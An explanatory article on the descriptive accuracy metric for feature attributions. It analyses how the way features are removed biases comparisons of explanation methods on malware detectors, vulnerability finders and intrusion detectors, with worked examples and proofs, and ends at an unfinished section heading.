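# Descriptive accuracy: how a test of feature attributions depends on the way features are removed

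## What is descriptive accuracy meant to measure?

Descriptive accuracy (DA) is a score for explanations of a machine-learning model's predictions. To compute it, a researcher takes one input, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how much of the original prediction remains. A small remainder counts in favour of the explanation, because it suggests that the model needed those features. The test comes from computer security. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare six explanation methods on neural networks that detect malware and software vulnerabilities. Researchers working on images and text use nearly the same test under other names.

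DA evaluates feature attributions. A feature attribution gives each input feature a relevance score, which is a number for the feature's contribution to one prediction. The score is positive if the feature counted towards the prediction and negative if it counted against it.

### Explanations without an answer key

One of the networks in that comparison, Drebin+, classifies Android applications as malicious or harmless. Its inputs are thousands of features taken from the application's files, such as the permissions it requests, the hardware it uses, network addresses, and suspicious calls to the Android API, the set of functions that Android offers to applications. An analyst who receives an alarm cannot tell from the network's weights what caused it, so she runs an explanation method and checks the features it ranks highest, typically about ten. If they include a permission to send text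 messages and a web address with a bad reputation, she will probably confirm the alarm. She is right to rely on the list only if those features actually affected the network's output.

She also has to choose a method, and Warnecke and colleagues found that the top features differed considerably from one method to the next. On VulDeePecker, a network that searches C and C++ code for vulnerabilities, all six methods produced different top tens. One of their examples is a short program that copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. Integrated Gradients gives high relevance to the call `wmemset`, which fills the source string with a letter. LIME gives high relevance to `memmove`, which does the copying, and counts `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability.

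A prediction can be checked against the correct answer, which is whether the program has the flaw, but there is usually no correct answer to check an explanation against. As Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, having one would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, and explanation methods exist because people lack that knowledge. Inspecting an explanation by eye does not show whether it is accurate either. If it looks odd, the method may have failed on a sound model, or it may have correctly described a flawed one.

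### Faithfulness and plausibility

A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation of the buffer example, but only by judging the code, where the overflow happens in the `memmove` line. If `wmemset` appeared mostly in the vulnerable programs in the training data, the network could have learned to react to it, and the explanation that looks worse to the programmer would then be correct.

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computes, from its plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what a person expects. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that an explanation can have one without the other. The difference matters in practice for security systems, where Warnecke and colleagues found that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions of all four systems they examined. A faithful explanation of such a system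 will look wrong to an expert, but the expert needs to see it to repair the system.

Some recent evaluations in network security measure plausibility. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) takes the features that security analysts identified as the ground truth and computes what share of them appears among the explanation's top features. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (2025) does much the same with feature sets drawn from security knowledge bases or expert input, and also computes what share of the explanation's top features belongs to the expert set. Both have a ground truth to compare against because they measure agreement with expert knowledge rather than faithfulness to the detector. If a detector relies on an artefact of its training data, a faithful explanation would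 score lower on either measure. DA uses no expert list and attempts to measure faithfulness.

### Two uses of the term

The phrase "descriptive accuracy" also has an older and broader use. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, proposed three standards for interpretations of models. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures the relationships the model learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. This definition of descriptive accuracy sets a goal without specifying how to measure it, and it applies to any kind of interpretation, including one read directly from a simple model. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) uses the term in the same way.

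Anyone who wants to quantify the broad notion has to devise a measure. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, split it into stability, meaning similar feature rankings when the data change slightly, and trueness, the probability that a method returns the true ranking. Since nobody knows the true ranking, they could only put an upper bound on trueness. They refitted the model on resampled data many times and used the frequency of the most common ranking of the top three features as the bound. This bound would be at its maximum even for a method that returned the same wrong ranking every time.

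Warnecke and colleagues gave the same name to the removal test. The procedure has since changed, even within security. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, combine relevance scores from many samples into one ranking for the whole dataset, leave out the top 5, 10, 25 or more features, and measure the model's overall accuracy. Their definition leaves the features out of training as well as testing. A model trained without a feature can learn to rely on a substitute, so their figure reflects how useful the features are for the task more than how well any single prediction is explained. From here on, DA means the removal test applied to single predictions, without retraining the model.

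### The removal test and its relatives

Warnecke and colleagues present the test as an indirect strategy, because the relation between features and a prediction is hard to assess directly. The steps are short:

1. Rank the features of one input by relevance score.
2. Remove the top k features and run the model on what remains.
3. Read the model's score for the class that it originally predicted.

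Repeating this for larger values of k gives a curve, and a steep early fall indicates a better explanation. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference, which identifies what a factor contributes by comparing a case that has it with an otherwise identical case that lacks it.

The second step is difficult because a typical neural network needs a value in every input position and has no setting for "absent". Removing a feature therefore means replacing its value with another. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a review of the mathematical definitions in this field, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn that the choice of replacement value significantly affects the results of such tests.

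Removal tests are common. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted 362 publications into 41 groups of similar metrics, one of which consists of removal tests. DFKI, the German research centre where they work, classifies these tests in its online catalogue by how they remove features and measure the effect. A test can remove a fixed amount at once or proceed step by step. It can start with the most relevant features, to check that the model relies on what the explanation ranked highly, or with the least relevant, to check that the explanation left nothing important out. It can record the raw change in the output, a relative change or a loss of accuracy, and it can summarise a curve as an average or an area. Many researchers add a control, such as removing features in random order. DA starts with the most relevant features. DFKI lists it among the tests that remove a fixed amount, although Warnecke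 and colleagues removed features successively in their experiments and plotted the curve.

The best-known relatives differ from DA in small ways:

- Pixel flipping, from work by Bach and colleagues in 2015, changes the highest-ranked pixels of an image one after another and follows the fall in the model's output.
- Deletion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed for images in 2018, condenses that curve into the area under it. Its mirror image, insertion, starts from an uninformative image and adds the highest-ranked pixels.
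- Comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed for text in 2019, removes a set proportion of the highest-ranked words and reports the drop in the prediction, so that a higher value is better. DA reports what is left, so that a lower value is better.
- Fidelity has no single procedure. In work on graph neural networks it is often the drop after the removal of important nodes or connections, but Subhash and colleagues also apply the word to the agreement between a model and a simpler model that imitates it, and Dembinsky and colleagues use it for the general goal of reflecting the model's true reasoning.

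An explanation can be tested without knowing the correct explanation or running the model on inputs with features missing. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) takes the top features of an explanation and measures how well a nearest-neighbour classifier, which averages over the most similar data points, can recover the model's prediction from those features alone. However, a feature that the model ignores can still predict its output if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

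### How the main explanation methods compute their scores

Many explanation methods also work by removing features. Covert and colleagues counted 26 that measure a feature's influence by simulating its absence. Six methods appear often in comparisons that use DA or related measures, and they differ in how closely they follow this approach.

Occlusion, the simplest attribution method, replaces one feature or image patch, runs the model again and uses the drop in the prediction as the relevance score.

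LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many copies of the input, removes a random selection of features from each, and records the model's output for every copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the relevance scores.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout fairly among cooperating players. A feature's score is its average contribution to the prediction over all possible sets of the other features. Because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features, the common version, KernelSHAP, samples them and fits a weighted regression as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

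Plain gradients need access to the inside of the network. The score of feature i is the derivative of the output y with respect to that feature, $r_i = \partial y/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the feature. It describes the model's behaviour at the input and can be a poor predictor of how the output changes when a feature is removed.

Integrated Gradients covers the longer distance. It begins at a reference input x′, an "empty" input that is often a vector of zeros, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

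$$r_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its output for x′.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into that unit, keeping the total the same from layer to layer. The amounts that reach the input layer are the relevance scores.

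| Method | What it changes while computing scores | What it puts there |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One feature or patch at a time | Usually zero |
| LIME | Random groups of features | A default value (images) or draws from a replacement distribution (tables); zero in the account of Warnecke and colleagues |
| SHAP | Groups of features in many combinations | Values drawn from the data, over which it averages; zero in the account of Warnecke and colleagues |
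| Plain gradients | Each feature, by an infinitesimal amount | Nothing; the feature stays |
| Integrated Gradients | All features together, in small steps | Values between the reference input and the actual input |
| LRP | Nothing in the input | Nothing; it redistributes the output score |

The entries for LIME and SHAP show that a method's name doesn't determine how it replaces features. Covert and colleagues list different replacements for LIME on images and on tables, while Warnecke and colleagues describe both LIME and SHAP as setting random entries of the input to zero. To know how a published score was computed, a reader has to check the implementation.

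### The three parts of a perturbation strategy

A perturbation strategy is the full procedure for removing features. It specifies the unit that changes, the replacement value, and the number of units that change at once.

A feature may be a pixel or a patch of an image, or a word or one of the numbers that encode it. VulDeePecker feeds each piece of code, or token, to its network as a list of 200 numbers. LIME and SHAP remove whole tokens, whereas the gradient methods and LRP score each number and then add up the scores for each token.

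A replacement value can be harmless in one kind of data and strange in another. For an Android application, a zero for a permission means the application does not request it, which is common. In a photograph, a block of zeros is typically a black or grey patch, and the model may respond to the patch as if it were part of the scene. Covert and colleagues list methods that instead blur the region, extend neighbouring pixel values into it, or fill it with a generative model's output.

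The number of features removed at once matters whenever features can substitute for one another. Suppose a detector gives an application a malware score of 0.9 if it has at least one of two suspicious features, and 0.1 if it has neither. For an application with both, occlusion assigns each feature a relevance of zero, because removing one leaves the score at 0.9. Removing both lowers the score by 0.8, and each has a Shapley value of 0.4. All these calculations use the same model and replacement value.

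Anyone who computes DA has to make the same three choices for the test. If these choices match those used in one of the explanation methods being compared, that method may gain a matching advantage, which is a better score that does not come from explaining the model better.

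## How is descriptive accuracy computed, and what did the first studies find?

Warnecke and colleagues define DA in one formula. Let x be an input, f the network, and c the class that the network originally predicted for x. Then

$$DA_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the k features with the highest relevance scores, not the first k features in the input. The subscript c indicates the network's score for class c. This class stays fixed, so DA still measures the remaining score for the original class if the network switches to another class after the removal. The definition sets removed features to zero, although the same study uses other replacements for two of its four systems.

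### From a ranking to a curve

Imagine a malware detector whose score is a simple sum. Every application starts at 0.05. The detector adds 0.40 for permission to send text messages, 0.30 for a web address with a bad reputation, 0.15 for reading the phone's state and 0.05 for using the touchscreen. An application with all four features scores 0.95. Explanation A ranks the features in this order, and explanation B ranks them in reverse. Setting them to zero one after another gives two curves:

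| Features removed (k) | Score left under A | Score left under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The average of the five values is 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. Both curves start and end at the same points because the ranking doesn't matter when all the features are present or all are gone. In a model of this kind, removing a feature lowers the score by exactly that feature's contribution, so removing the largest contributions first gives the lowest possible curve at every k. This is why a steep early fall counts as a sign of a good explanation.

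The argument is weaker for neural networks, which are not simple sums. When features can substitute for one another, the first removal may have no effect even if the ranking is perfect. The argument also assumes that the score falls because the network has lost information, not because it reacts to the zeros themselves.

DA depends only on the order of the relevance scores, not their size. Warnecke and colleagues compared two explanations of one sample of GoldDream, an Android malware family. With scores scaled to lie between −1 and 1, 14 instructions scored above 0.2 under one method and 2,048 did under the other. An analyst can read 14 instructions but not 2,048, yet the two explanations would have identical DA curves if they ranked the instructions in the same order. Warnecke and colleagues therefore measure the concentration of relevance separately and call it sparsity.

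The formula also means that removing a feature whose value is already zero changes nothing. For example, a detector may treat the absence of a common permission as a sign of malware. If an explanation correctly ranks this absence first, the first removal does not improve the explanation's score.

A single input gives only one curve, so researchers average the remaining scores over many inputs at each k. A network's raw outputs have no fixed scale, and a few large values could dominate the average. Warnecke's doctoral thesis, *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), restates the study and recommends applying the softmax function before averaging. Softmax turns the outputs for all classes into positive numbers that add up to 1.

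The last step is to take the area under the averaged curve. The curves in the thesis run to 40 removed features, or 400 for one system, but all the published areas are below 1. The areas have evidently been divided by the length of the axis, so each one is the average remaining score over that range.

### The comparison of six methods

Warnecke and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2019 and presented it at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020. They rebuilt four security systems from the literature, using networks of four to six layers, and chose a replacement for the removed features to suit each type of input.

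| System | Task | Input | Accuracy | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Thousands of features of the application | 0.980 | Zero |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 features of the document | 0.994 | Zero |
| DAMD | Android malware | Bytecode, with more than 500,000 instructions in the largest applications | 0.949 | A no-op, an instruction that does nothing |
| VulDeePecker | Vulnerabilities in C and C++ code | 50 tokens of 200 numbers each | 0.908 | A vector of 200 zeros |

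The six explanation methods were LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and LEMNA. LEMNA was designed for security and works like LIME, but it fits a weighted mixture of linear models instead of a single linear model. The team gave LIME and LEMNA 500 altered copies of each input, and approximated the integral in Integrated Gradients with 64 steps, or 256 on VulDeePecker.

These are the areas under the DA curves, where lower is better:

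| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Plain gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

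Integrated Gradients had the lowest area on three systems and was a close second to LIME on VulDeePecker. Its average area was 48% lower than SHAP's. On Mimicus+, removing the top 25 features ranked by Integrated Gradients, LRP or plain gradients brought the score down completely. On DAMD, only Integrated Gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal had much effect.

Warnecke and colleagues attribute the results to whether a method uses the network's internal parameters, as Integrated Gradients, LRP and plain gradients do, or only its inputs and outputs, as LIME, SHAP and LEMNA do. This cannot be the whole explanation, because plain gradients did poorly on DAMD and VulDeePecker and had a slightly worse average than LIME.

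DA was one of six criteria in the study, along with sparsity, stability between runs, speed, resistance to manipulation, and completeness, meaning that a method gives a usable explanation for every input. Based on all six, the study recommends Integrated Gradients and LRP, or LIME for analysts who cannot see inside the network.

### What the comparison leaves undecided

The study was not designed to test whether a method benefits from using the same replacement value as the test, but its results show that sharing the value is not enough to make a method score best. According to the paper, LIME and SHAP set random entries of the input to zero, and the test also uses zeros on Drebin+ and Mimicus+. Yet on both systems LIME and SHAP had higher, and therefore worse, areas than all three methods with access to the network.

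It could still have helped them, because LIME and SHAP had other handicaps. Both estimate their scores from random samples, which made the scores unstable. When the team ran LIME repeatedly on the same inputs, on average only 39% of its top ten features on Drebin+ matched between runs. On DAMD, where the team compared the top 50, under 2% matched. Rankings this unstable contain a lot of noise, which raises the area whatever replacement the method uses.

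The size of the input offers a plausible explanation of where LIME did well. With 500 altered copies, LIME has ten copies per token on VulDeePecker and nearly four per feature on Mimicus+, but far fewer copies than instructions on a large DAMD application. Its gap to Integrated Gradients grows in the same order:

- VulDeePecker, 50 tokens: level (0.571 against 0.574)
- Mimicus+, 135 features: 0.051 behind
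- Drebin+, thousands of features: 0.134 behind
- DAMD, up to more than 500,000 instructions: 0.420 behind

The four systems also differ in architecture and replacement value, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. Warnecke and colleagues also suggest that LIME may have had an advantage on VulDeePecker because it works on whole tokens, as the test does, while the gradient methods and LRP do not. However, SHAP and LEMNA also work on whole tokens, and their areas on VulDeePecker were 0.869 and 0.764, so any advantage LIME gained this way did not extend to them.

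Two methods can have nearly equal DA areas and still explain an individual sample differently. Integrated Gradients and LIME disagreed about `wmemset` in the buffer example, which the authors use to show why a measure such as DA is necessary. Averaged over the VulDeePecker dataset, however, the two methods' DA areas differ by only 0.003.

Warnecke and colleagues give a vector of zeros as an example of a reference input when they introduce Integrated Gradients, but their experimental setup does not specify which one they used. The thesis adds only that the network's output for the reference input should be close to 0. If the reference input was zero, Integrated Gradients, the most successful method, measured contributions against the same value that the test substituted for removed features on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, and probably on VulDeePecker too. LRP puts no replacement values into the input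 and still came within about 0.05 of Integrated Gradients on every system, so a method can do well without explicitly making the test's replacements.

The studies tested each system with only one replacement, so they don't show how much the results depend on that choice. For instance, nobody removed Drebin+ features by setting them to their average values, or replaced DAMD instructions with random ones. Warnecke acknowledges in the thesis that one could instead use a neutral value suited to the task, but reports the same areas as before.

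The comparison also lacks a random ordering, which would show how far the score falls when features are removed regardless of their attributions. The need is clearest on VulDeePecker, where the curve runs until 40 of the 50 tokens are removed. By then, almost any order of removal might lower the score.

Harmless applications can cause the opposite problem. Warnecke and colleagues found that setting random features to zero usually left a harmless application classified as harmless, because malicious behaviour depends on a few specific features. About 41% of the applications in the DAMD dataset are harmless. If their scores barely change whichever features are removed first, no method could achieve an area much below 0.41 on a sample with the same share of harmless applications, and the 0.499 achieved by Integrated Gradients would be close to the best possible result.

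### Removing nodes from a graph

Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), a team that included two members of the original group, adapted DA to graph neural networks in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*. The input to these networks is a program represented as a graph. The nodes are elements of the code, such as statements and variables, and the edges represent syntax, the order of execution and the flow of data.

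This version deletes nodes from the graph, so it needs no replacement value. However, deleting a node also deletes its connections, which changes the structure of the network's input. Because program graphs vary greatly in size, Ganz and colleagues remove a percentage of the nodes instead of a fixed number, with k set to 1, 5, 10, 15, 30, 50 and 75%. They then measure how much accuracy the model loses over the test set. A larger area under the resulting curve is better here because it means a larger loss of accuracy.

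They compared twelve methods on three models: Devign and ReVeal, which look for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and BGNN4VD, which they trained on a Java dataset called Vulas. As a control, they gave the nodes random relevance scores. These are the areas for seven of the methods and the control:

| Method | Devign | ReVeal | Vulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
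| CAM | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plain gradients | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| LRP | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| PGExplainer | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

CAM (class activation mapping) weights the features in the network's last hidden layer by their connection to the output. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and the team had tuned its noise settings using DA on ReVeal. GNNExplainer searches each graph for a small part that preserves the prediction, and PGExplainer trains a second network to find such parts.

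A different method came first on each model. CAM, the best on ReVeal, shared last place on Vulas. Integrated Gradients led on Devign but was barely better than random scores on Vulas. Integrated Gradients used a reference input with all node features set to zero, whereas the test removed whole nodes, so the two did not remove features in the same way.

The control row, which uses random scores, is the most informative. On ReVeal, random scores did better than eleven of the twelve methods. Without this comparison, PGExplainer's score of 0.16 would look like a moderate success.

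A likely reason is that many methods gave most of their relevance to the root of the graph, the node at the top of the syntax tree. When Ganz and colleagues removed the root nodes, accuracy fell by only 8% on Vulas, 5% on ReVeal and not at all on Devign. They concluded that the models did not concentrate on the root nodes as the explanations implied. A method that ranks such nodes highest, so that they are removed first, can easily do worse than chance.

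Another reason the scores on Devign are hard to interpret is that the team could not reproduce the model's published performance. Their version reached only 56% accuracy on a dataset split equally between vulnerable and harmless functions. Accuracy that close to chance has little room to fall, so they measured the drop in the F1 score instead, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities found.

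Ganz and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer or PGExplainer for locating vulnerabilities, although SmoothGrad had the best DA score on Vulas. SmoothGrad gave high relevance only to connections that represent syntax, which reveal little about a vulnerability. PGExplainer scored lower but gave more relevance to connections that represent the flow of data. They also suspect that the models had learned artefacts of the datasets, in which case SmoothGrad may have described its model correctly.

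### One ranking for a whole dataset

The 2025 study of network intrusion detection by Arreche and Abdallah differs more from the original definition because it uses a single feature ranking for the whole dataset and retrains the models. It uses three attribution methods, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLift. DeepLift takes the difference between the network's outputs for an input and a reference input, and passes it backwards through the network.

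On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, a dataset of real network traffic with 29 features, accuracy fell from about 0.7 to about 0.3 when features were removed according to the rankings from Integrated Gradients and LRP. On CICIDS-2017, a benchmark with 78 features, accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.79 with the rankings from Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, and it stayed level or rose with LRP's. On the third dataset, NSL-KDD, accuracy declined most clearly with LRP's ranking.

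Arreche and Abdallah suggest that the features of CICIDS-2017 may contribute almost equally, or that relationships between them keep the accuracy high. Retraining makes the second explanation more likely. The way they build the ranking may also help explain the flat LRP curve. For LRP and Integrated Gradients, they add up each feature's scores over all samples, so a feature that counts strongly towards one prediction and strongly against another can end up with a sum near zero and a low rank, even though the model relies on it in both cases.

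### Why the scores do not carry over between papers

Integrated Gradients has an area of 0.446 on Drebin+ and 0.31 on Devign, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. The first is the average score left, where lower is better, as is usual for DA, while the second is based on a loss, where higher is better.

If both papers measure the score for the original class, the area for the drop is the average starting score minus the area for what is left. A starting score close to 1 would therefore turn 0.446 into about 0.55. A loss of accuracy can't be converted this way. Suppose a model wrongly flags a harmless function, and an explanation correctly identifies the code responsible. Removing that code corrects the mistake, so the score for the original class falls, which counts in favour of the explanation, but the model's accuracy rises, which counts against it.

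Softmax creates a difficulty even between papers that both use class scores. With two classes, the softmax score depends only on the margin m between the raw outputs:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Suppose an input has a margin of 10, and two features contribute 5 each. The score starts at 0.99995. Removing the first feature reduces it to 0.993, and removing the second reduces it to 0.5. Both features contribute equally to the raw output, but removing the first barely lowers the curve. The curve for a very confident network can therefore start flat even when the explanation is good. Multiplying all the raw outputs by a positive constant changes the curve and the area under it without changing any of the network's decisions.

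The meaning of the area also depends on the range of k. Forty features are 80% of a VulDeePecker input and 30% of a Mimicus+ input, while 400 instructions are less than 0.1% of the largest DAMD applications. Ganz and colleagues avoid this problem by using percentages, but their range extends to 75% of the nodes. If they measured the area along the true axis, about four fifths of the range lies above 15%, although they use only the top 10% to build a compact explanation for an analyst. Arreche and Abdallah list the values of k as 0, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 70 in one place and as 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80 in another.

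Even over the same range, two curves with equal areas can differ in ways that matter to the analyst. One curve may fall to 0.5 at once and stay there, while another stays at 1 for half the range and then falls to 0, giving both an area of 0.5. The first explanation is much more useful to an analyst who reads only the top ten features, but only the curve or DA at k = 10 would show this.

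## Why can the score favour an explanation that removes features in the same way?

An occlusion score is how much the prediction falls when one feature is replaced, and DA with k = 1 is the prediction that remains after the same replacement. If both use the same replacement value, computing the occlusion scores already produces every possible result of this test. In his thesis, Warnecke describes DA as related to occlusion, with the relevance scores determining which features to occlude.

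### The proof for a single feature

Let $b_i$ be the replacement value for feature i, and let $x^{i \to b}$ be the input with only feature i replaced. The occlusion score of feature i is

$$o_i = f(x)_c - f(x^{i \to b})_c$$

An explanation that ranks feature t first therefore has

$$DA_1 = f(x^{t \to b})_c = f(x)_c - o_t$$

The term $f(x)_c$ is the same for every explanation, so DA₁ is lowest when $o_t$ is largest. Occlusion ranks the feature with the largest $o_i$ first, so no other explanation can have a lower DA₁ on a test that uses b, although one with the same top feature will have the same DA₁. This is true for every input, so it is also true for the average over any dataset.

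The proof holds for any model, provided that occlusion and the test change the same unit, such as a whole token, and measure the same output. Occlusion must also rank features by the signed fall, because ranking by absolute change may put first a feature whose removal raises the score. If the replacement is random, both calculations must average over the draws.

The proof does not require b to be a sensible value. Suppose b lies far outside the training data and the network reacts to it erratically. Occlusion with b would then rank the features by these erratic reactions and still achieve the lowest possible DA₁.

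Warnecke's comparison of six methods does not include occlusion. He explains that occlusion is difficult to apply to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, because it is unclear how to occlude a token that the network receives as a vector. The same problem arose in the DA test of VulDeePecker, which is a recurrent network, and Warnecke and his colleagues solved it by replacing tokens with vectors of zeros. If occlusion had also used zero vectors, no method could have scored better on VulDeePecker at k = 1, because occlusion would have removed tokens in the same way as the test.

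### Additive models

For larger k, the result depends on how the effects of several removals combine. The simplest case is an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately:

$$f(x) = a + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

Replacing feature i lowers the output by $d_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(b_i)$, whatever else the test has already removed. Removing the features with the largest $d_i$ first therefore gives the lowest possible DA at every k, as it did for the malware detector whose score was a simple sum. Occlusion with b scores each feature by $d_i$, so it produces this order and has the smallest possible area under the curve.

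Integrated Gradients with b as its reference input gives the same scores, because integrating a derivative recovers the change in the function:

$$(x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i'(b_i + \alpha(x_i - b_i))\,d\alpha = g_i(x_i) - g_i(b_i)$$

Shapley values also agree, because the effect they average is always $d_i$ in an additive model. Any of the three methods is therefore optimal if it uses the test's replacement. If f is a two-class softmax score whose margin is additive, the same removal order is still best at every k, because the score increases with the margin.

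For example, suppose two analysts remove features from $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at x = (1, 2), where the output is 7. One replaces features with zeros, and the other uses typical values, which are 0 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$.

| Replacement used by occlusion | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Removed first | DA₁ on the zero test | DA₁ on the typical-value test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 | 4 | $x_2$ | 3 | 6 |
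| Typical values | 3 | 1 | $x_1$ | 4 | 4 |

Each explanation does better on the test that uses the same replacement values as it does. Yet both describe the model correctly, because $x_2$ adds 4 to the output compared with a value of zero, and 1 compared with its typical value. At k = 2 the two explanations give the same result on each test, because every feature has been removed. The output is then 0 on one test and 3 on the other.

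The replacement matters here because the typical value of $x_2$ is far from zero. In a linear model with weights $w_i$ and replacement values $b_i$, the occlusion score is $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, so features that are usually close to zero get similar scores whether they are replaced with zero or with their average. Many features of Drebin+, the Android malware detector, are probably like this, since most are absent from any one application. If 1% of applications have a feature, replacing a 1 with the average of 0.01 changes the input almost as much as replacing it with 0. If 90% of applications request a permission, replacing a 1 with the average of 0.9 changes the input only a tenth as much as replacing it with 0. On such a system, any advantage from matching zeros rather than averages would come mainly from the common features.

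At k = 1 there is also an upper limit on the advantage, which applies to any model. Suppose occlusion with the test's replacement b ranks feature i first, while occlusion with another replacement b′ ranks feature j first. The lead of the matching explanation is $o_i(b) - o_j(b)$. Because $o_j(b')$ is at least as large as $o_i(b')$,

$$o_i(b) - o_j(b) \le [o_i(b) - o_i(b')] + [o_j(b') - o_j(b)]$$

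Each bracket is the difference between the model's outputs when that one feature is replaced using b and using b′. If the two outputs are nearly equal, the lead must be small. In the example, the limit is 3 on both tests, and the actual leads are 1 on the zero test and 2 on the typical-value test.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear models in the same way for the deletion metric, which sums the model's output over all the steps. It shows that occlusion, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and RISE are all optimal when removed features are replaced with zeros. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. RISE hides random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. In a linear model, all four methods rank the features by $w_i x_i$.

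Picard and colleagues' second result concerns a test that adds random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to a feature instead of setting it to zero. On average, the noise shifts the output by half of $w_i$, whatever the value of the feature. They conclude that the optimal methods for this test are plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both return $w_i$. The published proof has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the lowest curve would come from ranking the largest weights last. The conclusion is correct if the test subtracts the noise.

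With that correction, the result shows that a method can benefit even if it replaces no features itself. Plain gradients use no replacement value, but they rank features by the same quantity that determines the fall in this test. In the numerical example, they would also rank $x_1$ first, as occlusion with typical values does, and would score best on the typical-value test for a reason unrelated to typical values.

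### When features interact

Most neural networks are not additive, and then a shared replacement guarantees much less. Consider

$$f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1x_3$$

at x = (1, 1, 1), with zeros as the replacement throughout. The output is 1.1. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ can substitute for each other, occlusion gives both a score of 0 and ranks $x_3$ first with 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

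| Method | Order of removal | DA₁ | DA₂ | DA₃ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Shapley values | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 |

Occlusion scores better at k = 1, as the proof shows it must, but only by 0.1. At k = 2 it scores worse by 0.9. Occlusion removes one feature at a time and the test now removes two, so their perturbation strategies no longer match, although they still use the same replacement value.

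Integrated Gradients can produce a third removal order. If $x_1$ is 1.01 instead of 1, it is larger than $x_2$ along the straight line from zero to the input, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole maximum to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. The features are then removed in the order $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$, leaving 1.1, 1.0 and 0. The Shapley order still leaves 1.1, 0.1 and 0. The three methods agree in every additive model but disagree here, even though they use the same replacement. For k > 1, sharing that replacement with the test doesn't guarantee any of them a good score.

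Experiments on text show the same pattern. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, compared five attribution methods on a classifier of film reviews based on the language model RoBERTa. Both their tests and their version of occlusion removed words by deleting them from the sentence. Deleting the single word that occlusion ranked highest changed the classifier's decision for 26.4% of the reviews, a larger share than for any other method. However, when they averaged the fall in the prediction over every possible number of deleted words, occlusion scored 0.509, below LIME (0.682), SHAP (0.612) and Integrated Gradients (0.525). Integrated Gradients scored higher than occlusion even though its reference input was a zero vector for each word, not a sentence with words missing.

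One reason is that features can be redundant. If a review calls a film great, superb and beautiful, occlusion may give all three words a low score.

### Explanations built to win the test

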